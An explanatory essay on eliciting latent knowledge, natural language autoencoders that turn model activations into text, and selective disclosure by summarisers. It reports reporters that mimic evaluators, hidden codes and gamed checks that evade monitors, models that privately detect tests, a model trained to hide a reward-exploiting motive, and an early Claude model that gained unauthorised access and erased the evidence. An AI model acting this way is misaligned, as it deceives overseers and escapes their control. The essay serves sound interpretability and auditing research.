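Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain facts of this kind. Their "narrow elicitation" covers questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to someone who knew what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases, and it may attribute to chance events that people can't understand.

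The reporter must correctly identify whether things look normal for the ordinary reason. A camera may show happy people because there are happy people in front of it. But the footage may come from somewhere else, the camera may be filming a video, or the people may be automata or actors. In each of these other cases, someone has worked to make the scene look ordinary. The reporter must distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't need to identify which of the others is true. The report tests this standard on four unusual cases.

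For example, suppose someone asks at 7:06 whether a chair is the one they were sitting on at 7:05. An AI that models the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no lasting object that corresponds to the chair. If nothing has happened to the chair, the AI should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is the person's explanation of why it looks the same. If somebody swapped it for a lookalike, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" would be false, even if the swap relied on unknown physics. If somebody replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people could disagree about whether it was still the same chair, but that explanation would still be false.

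In another case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but people blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. The reporter should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for this pattern of illness and something real caused it. If a poisoner had used the guest list to poison all ten, it should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure, because the concept is too vague. But even an answer that meets the narrow standard can leave a judgement gap, since people who hear that miasma was present may open the windows when they ought to keep the sick away from the healthy.

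Another example is a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch. Whether it counts as a strawberry depends on the definition, so a person who wants an ordinary one can ask where it came from instead. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed of another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history, so an honest answer would be that it came about in some way the person doesn't understand.

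Finally, imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and the machines tip him towards 7. It's acceptable for the reporter to call his choice random, because people have no better explanation of such choices. Then Alice asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, that Bob learned it at school and remembers it. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers the answer and produces the word for him, that explanation is false.

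### Whether narrow answers are enough

Narrow answers leave out most of what matters about the future, including whether an unfamiliar form of life has moral value. Christiano and colleagues think such answers may still be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their later selves. Questions about safety should also have clear answers as long as things are going well, because if it's unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

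The proposal turns this into a goal for an AI by having a person compare possible futures only by what happens to them over the next 24 hours, so they never have to judge a whole world. If they miss a meal in one future and eat in another, they would probably rather leave decisions to the version of themselves who ate. That later self then chooses who should decide next, and so on through a long series of people, each a little wiser, until the last one judges the far future. The AI has to keep people safe and hold on to enough resources and influence to act on their wishes once they have worked them out, but it doesn't have to predict what the last person will value.

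The argument assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans, and that people can accept a future where AI systems mostly wait for instructions. Small errors could also build up from one self to the next. Christiano and colleagues reply that human life already works this way, since the choices people make today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is true, but people today don't usually choose among futures that a powerful AI has found for them.

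The report says that narrow elicitation doesn't cover subtle manipulation. In its example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing looks wrong on any single day. The viewer doesn't understand how the advertisement worked, so the reporter can treat its effect as noise, as it could with Bob's choice of 7.

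The proposed defence compares possible futures rather than trying to detect the manipulation. Before watching, the viewer would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others. In almost all the futures where they watch a different one, they don't care about paperclips, so the AI should give little weight to the one future where they do. This idea has a problem, which Christiano and colleagues raise themselves. Perhaps people stay sane in normal air but would slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures of gases. Averaging over all the mixtures would then treat madness as the normal result. Christiano and colleagues suggest adding a presumption in favour of the conditions that people are adapted to. They also say it is very unclear whether an AI could answer so many questions about what would have happened otherwise. Even if the AI's narrow answers were perfectly honest,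 safety would therefore depend on a separate defence that exists only as a sketch.

### Whether compression favours honesty

If the training data can't be used to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, a penalty on complexity might still favour the direct translator. One hope is that honesty is simpler. The direct translator resembles a dictionary, with an entry for each human concept, while the human simulator needs all the concepts, the relations between them and a procedure for drawing conclusions from evidence.

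The Game of Life shows why this can fail. A dictionary entry for an object must contain the object's entire pattern, so the entry's length and the time needed to check for the pattern both grow in proportion to the number of cells. The human theory of how the object behaves grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator is both simpler and faster than the direct translator. More generally, the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours.

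A longer dictionary might still be worth its length, because it also describes the predictor. An entry such as "there is a diamond if nodes 38 and 187 are equal" works only for a predictor built in that way. The human simulator needs only the videos and would work with almost any predictor. If we penalise the combined complexity of the predictor and the reporter, we can use the dictionary to shorten our description of the predictor. But there is little to shorten if the predictor is huge and also simple to describe, like the Game of Life, which has three rules however many cells there are.

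The report's appendix on consistency and compression looks for a way to shorten the dictionary instead. Its deliberately unrealistic example is a predictor that models the world as quarks. A dictionary entry defining which arrangements of quarks are diamonds would be very long. The reporter could instead start from a few facts, such as that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle, and search for a function of the quarks that fits them. These facts may be enough to single out diamonds, and everything else people know about diamonds can then serve as a check. The resulting reporter could be shorter than a human simulator, which has to contain all of that knowledge. But "whatever people would take for a diamond" fits the same facts. The reporter's starting description would have to exclude this answer, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether any simple description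 does.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the vault's AI reads one memory location over and over, which looks harmless but can corrupt the camera feed. The predictor assigns a 49% chance to successful tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the robber. Before seeing the footage, people would put both chances at 1%. The camera ends up showing a safe diamond about half the time, and a person who sees it will think tampering and a real rescue equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, but almost no chance of both. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time, so these answers imply a strange negative correlation. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without that correlation.

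If a trainer penalised correlations of this sort, a dishonest reporter could learn what the trainer checks for and adjust its answers to pass. With a large enough predictor, that might take less computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument for this far from conclusive, and leave open the possibility that some consistency check would make honest translation take less computation than cheating.

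Another approach is to route the predictions themselves through human concepts. The network can predict the second part of the video only from the reporter's answers to questions in ordinary language. A human simulator would leave out whatever people fail to notice, so the predictions would be less accurate in cases that require better than human understanding. A direct translator would pass on more of the useful information, so training for accuracy should favour it.

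There are ways around this too. The predicting part could ask what the input was and do all the inference itself. The reporter could also hide information in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions where people don't know the truth. Penalties on long or unusually varied answers would make this harder but might reduce accuracy, and they wouldn't prevent hidden codes in general. As with the one contaminated well in a thousand, a fact can also matter greatly to the owner while hardly affecting the average prediction. Pressure to compress may well help with some predictors, but none of these schemes ensures an honest reporter for all of them.

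### What correct feedback guarantees

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which combine causal graphs with the influence diagrams of decision theory (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Such a diagram looks like a Bayes net, but some of its nodes are decisions and others are utilities. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of the utilities. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent knows the node's value when it decides.

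One example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Let $Y$ be whether the code is correct and $D$ the agent's answer. An engineer evaluates the answer, and the evaluation determines the reward. In training, the engineer can tell whether the code is correct, so the causal diagram has an arrow from $Y$ to the evaluation. Later the agent is given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the arrow disappears.

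An answer $D = y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if $y$ is the value that the agent itself considers most likely, which means that for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations})$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate, and repeats one of their rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. This definition asks only for a best guess. If a vault AI puts the chance of tampering at 40%, its honest answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" is "no", and most owners would want to hear about the 40%.

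Correct feedback rewards honesty. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee is rewarded for each correct one, they do best by always saying what they think is most likely, even if some of their beliefs are wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out $Y$, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

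They go on to prove two negative results about what an agent learns from such feedback:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent (one that earns the most reward possible under any change in its circumstances) gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Mistakes that are pure noise need not have this effect.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that says whatever the evaluator would believe.

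Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, which is a human simulator except that the evaluator need not be human. In their example, an agent that has learned to "say what the engineer would say" gets a perfect score in training and then approves code with bugs that the engineer can't see.

The paper's title claims more than this. The second result is that training *may* go wrong, and it applies only to methods that are no more likely to produce one agent than another equally capable one. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others, though nobody knows whether those are the honest ones. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on feedback about behaviour, but not the complexity penalties discussed above or methods that look inside the network.

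### Models that already have human concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The failure still occurs, even though the agent and the developers share the same concepts. This result is relevant to a natural objection to the whole problem, that large language models already think in human concepts because they learn from human writing. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly think in human concepts, but that some of their thinking might be quite alien and might become harder to understand as the models surpass human abilities.

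If the objection is right, it removes some of the difficulty. The direct translator's dictionary would be much shorter. For example, the neuron that Radford and colleagues found, which tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, would need only a one-line entry. The counterexamples in which honesty is too complicated would also be much weaker.

But a model trained on human writing also learns what people believe, what they overlook and how they get fooled, because this helps it predict what they write. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people, so the human simulator would also need less computation. The predictor may have one neuron for "there is a diamond" and another for "people think there is a diamond", and the two match in every case that people can check.

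A system can also know a concept without basing its reports on it, just as an accountant who falsifies the books still knows what "profit" means. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a clear failure only if the AI understands the question, which it could show, for instance, by predicting how people would talk about the diamond in many hypothetical cases. A human simulator passes that test easily because it works by predicting what people would say. Shared concepts make an honest translation easier to find, but people would still need to tell which of the two neurons the reporter is reading. They can't learn this from feedback on its answers, which is one reason to examine the network's internal activity directly, as natural language autoencoders do by turning it into text.

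## Turning neural activations into text

As a language model reads, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers use to predict the next word. A natural language autoencoder turns one of these lists into a few short paragraphs of English. The activation takes the place of the world state, the paragraphs are the summary, and the evaluator is usually a researcher checking a model for dangerous behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

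The main precursor is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Researchers train it on activations whose content they already know, often because they told the original model what to talk about. This limits the training to questions people can answer, as with the reporter in the SmartVault. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about a memorable brand name. A natural language autoencoder gets no question, so it has no such cue.

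### From numbers to words and back

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a smaller code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In this case the code is English text. The system uses three copies of the same language model:

- The target model is the one under study. It supplies the activations and never changes.
- The verbalizer receives an activation at the point where a word would normally enter the network, together with a fixed instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
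- The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's text and outputs an estimate of the original numbers.

A fresh copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word, so its descriptions are nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points. For each snippet, it writes a summary listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

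Claude sees only the snippet during this stage, not the activation. The verbalizer therefore starts out writing what an outside reader would guess, and any progress towards a direct translator must come from the second stage.

In that stage, the verbalizer writes several texts $s$ for each activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns each text into an estimate $\hat{h}(s)$. The reward is the negative squared error:

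$$r(h, s) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(s) \rVert^2$$

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce texts that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same texts to make better estimates. This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start. They think the text might still become garbled with enough training, though they haven't seen this happen.

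They report results as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(s) \rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

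The remaining 20 to 40% could contain anything, so a good score doesn't make the text a sufficient summary, as with the average of the wells. The text also covers only one layer. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose which tokens to run it on.

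### Does the text track the activation?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text contained "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. To test whether the model was using this plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

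This steering worked about half the time, with the new line ending in "mouse" or "house". Other attempts produced odd phrases such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, may be spread over several words, or may be damaged during reconstruction.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no number. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's background instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. However, small changes to the prompt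 altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Claude's public interface.

The language-switching case is more convincing because the final evidence came from the training data rather than from the method itself. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the verbalizer's texts referred to the eventual language well before the model switched to it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the references began before the user had mentioned vodka, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the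 training data and found such examples.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Companies test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use and may never mention its suspicion. To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer at 50 random points in each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 texts referred to an evaluation. A language model graded the texts, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 texts they graded by hand.

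Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the suspicion and checked whether the measure moved with them:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. In real coding sessions it flagged 2 transcripts out of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
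- They steered the model towards or away from internal patterns associated with being tested. The measure rose and fell accordingly in all six evaluations where they steered both ways.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work for general readers, reports that the measure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark, 16% on a test for destructive actions, and under 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.

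These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything. Checking 100 points in each response instead of 50 would raise them. In one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the percentage was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because the 50 random points missed the short passage where it did so.

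### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 things that all such graders like, including chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

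An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and won if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in its graders. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time, and agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the network. One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate features. It revealed individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

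That is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained at a later layer revealed particular biases but never the idea of exploiting a grader. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have learned about the Oxford study from the same documents. Some of what it wrote could have come from that training rather than from the activation. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to know what information the model was using at a particular moment, though it hardly matters when the auditor wants to know what the model has learned.

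Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the texts give a reader any information that the original document does not. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the document. It had evidently picked up information that it couldn't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the document alone, so auditors of a small model could often use a stronger reader instead of an autoencoder. No stronger reader is available for the most capable models, where the method would be most valuable.

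The method did less well at identifying what caused an error. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and tested whether the verbalizer's text revealed that the mark had caused the error. Performance didn't improve after the first 100 rounds of training, or with any of their changes to the method. They suspect activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

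### How much of the text is true

The verbalizer's texts contain many confabulations, which are specific claims that the described state doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input because anyone can compare those with the original. For one passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source that the passage never mentions. In the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details.

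Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so auditors have a rough way to sort true claims from false ones.

Results are worse for open models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for public use. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in their descriptions, depending on the model. Yet a reader who had only the description could pick the true continuation of the source text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Both results can hold because a description can be wrong about most details and still point to the right passage.

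The 76 to 93% figure is probably too pessimistic as a measure of faithfulness to the activation, because a correct statement about the model's own processing might have no support in the source text and would then count as unsupported. The figure also can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.6, because the two groups used different judges.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, since deleting a true claim from a description hurts reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved.

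They also found that one kind of information doesn't increase the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the verbalizer's text rules out north and south. The text is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The reconstructor's single best guess is therefore no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for narrowing the options.

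Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, a text that rules out north now helps. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method could still reward unsupported wording.

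For the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check each description against the source text, and they rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is rarely false. The check covers only claims about the source text, not the claims that matter most to an auditor, which are about the reasoning of the model being described.

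### Starting from false descriptions

If accurate reconstruction required true descriptions, a verbalizer that learned false descriptions in its warm start would have to unlearn them. Researchers tested this in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, using Anthropic's released code. They had Claude write warm-start descriptions that were related to the text but false, then ran the usual second stage.

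The resulting autoencoder explained almost as much of the variance as a control with an ordinary warm start (0.68 against 0.70), but far fewer of its claims were plausible, meaning that they fitted the source text (0.7% against 7.6%). The control's share of plausible claims was 21% after its warm start and fell as the variance it explained rose.

Training did remove some kinds of irrelevant content. The researchers had Claude end every warm-start description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the second stage. They then had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout the descriptions. After 100 rounds, 9% of the verbalizer's texts still mentioned the city. By the end only 2 in 1,000 did, and neither expressed any fondness for it. The verbalizer has limited space, and words that don't vary with the activation don't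 help the reconstructor.

False claims can survive because they may still vary with the activation. The researchers suggest two explanations:

- A few true fragments may do most of the work. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when asked to make things up, and the passage about that word matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder that they trained on these final passages alone still explained 0.67 of the variance.
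- The falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of detail for recipes and another for legal documents, the reconstructor can learn to recognise the type of document from the invention.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims are far more often true, although it explained less of the variance (about 61%). A larger model might therefore recover better after starting with false descriptions. But something other than the reward would have to drive that recovery, because the false descriptions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones.

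### Changing one claim at a time

An auditor's decision may depend on a single claim, so a score for the whole text isn't enough. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The overall score changed little when the text was paraphrased but fell sharply when the content words were masked, which suggests that it depends on the text's general subject and very little on its details.

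The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is in the activation. Dingeto also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read specific facts directly from the activations. It recovered these facts about three times less accurately than the general subject. Much of the missing detail was apparently never in the activation at that layer, so a better verbalizer could not have reported it.

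Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result by using the reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor chose the correct description of an activation over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 35 comparisons the difference could easily be chance. Denamganaï attributes the contrast to the verbalizer being trained to help the reconstructor find one activation, not to help anyone choose between two accounts of the same activation.

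The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which false wording carries real information. Dingeto found such codes in all five of his standard training runs in a small artificial setting, where he generated stories from templates and so knew which statements were true. When he replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the coded wording affected reconstruction much less, while true claims kept their effect.

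Larger systems have so far shown little sign of a hidden language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the Claude descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï likewise found that a paraphrase by an uninvolved model made almost no difference. The false claims in these systems look more like imprecise statements about the right subject than like parts of a hidden language.

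Dingeto tried two remedies that still relied on reconstruction. The first rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction, but the verbalizer learned to rearrange its sentences, and its claims depended no more on the activation than before. The second trained the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions, which destroyed information that a probe could previously extract.

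His own proposal, called RECAP, trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. During training, small classifiers attached to the model's internal layers predict those facts, and training adjusts the activations to make those predictions accurate. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

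On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the improvement was partial. With RECAP, 44% of the verbalizer's statements about whether chosen words had occurred in the text were correct, compared with 6% without it. A separate probe was more reliable. Given a random true claim and a random false one, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. It stayed at 95% when an adversary inserted lies into the descriptions that lowered the reconstruction score as little as possible. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than chance against these lies.

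With this remedy, an evaluator checks the activation directly instead of trusting the text. The check covers only facts that somebody chose before training, and RECAP gave no advantage for other words. This brings back the circularity problem from the wells, because developers would have to know in advance which facts an evaluator will care about. They would also have to keep using the method throughout training, because the facts became hard to read again after a few hundred steps of further training without it. Even then, a fact that is easy to read may have no effect on what the model does.

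### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that these failures follow from the reward itself. They imagine a two-part description of an activation. The first part is that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score, even though the second part is what an auditor wants to know.

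They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a suspect's shirt well enough for the police to pick out the right person without knowing what that person did that night. Faithfulness, meaning that claims are true of the state they describe, needs a different kind of test. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature for Texas. Replacing it with a feature for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the original feature had not represented the state, the swap probably would not have had this effect.

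The developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, largely agree about the reward and never treat a good reconstruction as proof of a claim. They read descriptions for themes rather than details, give more weight to points that recur across neighbouring words, and look for independent evidence before relying on a finding. In the language-switching case, the training data provided that evidence. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and correctly answered 491. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influence through the network supported this. When used this way, the text only has to be good enough to suggest where to look.

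Šekrst and Geld accept this practice for ordinary behaviour, but object that auditors lack independent evidence where they need it most, such as for deception, hidden goals and unspoken suspicion of a test. The three comparisons on evaluation awareness show that some internal state responds to the difference between tests and real use. But a state that only registered artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way, so the comparisons don't show that "the model believes it is being tested" is the right description.

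That is a fair criticism of the label, but auditors may still be able to do more than read for themes in such cases. Šekrst and Geld suggest a further test based on the rhyme experiment. An auditor can edit the claim about what the state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This doesn't require observing a belief. For many safety decisions, it would be enough to know that a state makes the model behave better in tests, whatever we call the state.

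Bazzani and Mossing describe a case where this would matter. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system than it was allowed, then removed the evidence. The verbalizer's texts described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor can confirm the clean-up from the transcript, but not the motive. One way to test the motive is to steer the model with a version of the text in which nobody is watching for such behaviour. If the model then acted differently, that would support the description, but a lack of change would be much weaker evidence against it, because steering failed about half the time even for the rhyme, where the finished couplet clearly showed the plan.

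## True summaries that leave things out

A summary can lead to the wrong verdict even if every claim in it is true. In world B, where one well in the water supply is badly contaminated, the median well holds 4 units, the average is 5, and 99.9% of the wells are far below the legal limit. An official who reads those three statements will probably approve the water supply, and a fact-checker will find nothing to correct.

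Two summarisers could write that same text for different reasons. One has room for three figures and uses the same three for every water supply. It leaves out the bad well because space was short and the fixed choice of figures was poor. The other is aiming for approval, so it looks at the readings first and picks the figures that look best. This is selective disclosure, which means reporting only true things, chosen to influence the verdict.

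One summary rarely shows whether a summariser left something out for lack of space or to win approval, but several might. If a summariser reports the highest reading when it is 5 but switches to the median when the highest is 1,004, it is choosing the statistic for effect. Allowing more space also helps, because a summariser that only lacked space should eventually mention the contaminated well, while one that selects facts to win approval can add more good news.

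### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have argued that selective disclosure should defeat itself. Suppose plans have a quality grade from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. The summariser wants the evaluator to think well of the plan, and can either prove its grade or say nothing. If all summarisers said nothing, the evaluator would assume the average grade, 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would prove their grade too. Silence would then mean a 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so those with a 2 would do the same. Only summarisers with a 1 would stay silent, and the evaluator could infer their grade.

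This is called unravelling. The usual sources are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has $N$ pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he can't report anything false. For example, he might say that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much.

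The proof is short. Let $\theta$ be the product's quality, $x$ the salesman's data and $r(x)$ his report. He always has the option of disclosing everything, so whatever he reports instead must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high:

$$E[\theta \mid r(x)] \;\ge\; E[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x$$

But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is not too optimistic on average. Averaged over all the data the salesman might have had, the buyer's estimate from the report and the estimate from the full data both equal $E[\theta]$. Since the first is never below the second, the two must always be equal. In Milgrom's model the buyer's decision depends only on this estimate, so the report is a sufficient summary even if the salesman leaves some things out.

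The argument needs several assumptions:

- The evaluator can verify every claim, so the summariser can't report anything false.
- The evaluator can also verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and therefore notices when something is missing.
- Sending and reading information costs nothing, however much of it there is.
- The evaluator knows which verdict the summariser is aiming for.
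- The evaluator draws the sceptical conclusion from silence and acts on it.

### Where unravelling breaks down

An official who knows that every well gets a lead test will notice if a lead result is missing. But the full state of a factory or a computer's memory contains billions of facts, most of which the evaluator has never thought about, and any readable summary omits nearly all of them. The evaluator can't treat each omission as bad news without assuming the worst about everything and rejecting every plan. An omission is informative only if the evaluator expected the fact to be reported. A standard form can create that expectation, but only for the questions on it, which brings back the circularity problem.

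An evaluator who doesn't know how much there was to report can also overrate good results. Suppose a summariser runs tests whose scores are random, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and reports only the best three. Those three will average about 8.2 if it ran 10 tests and about 9.98 if it ran 1,000. An evaluator who believes it ran only 10 will take an average of 9.98 as a sign of real quality.

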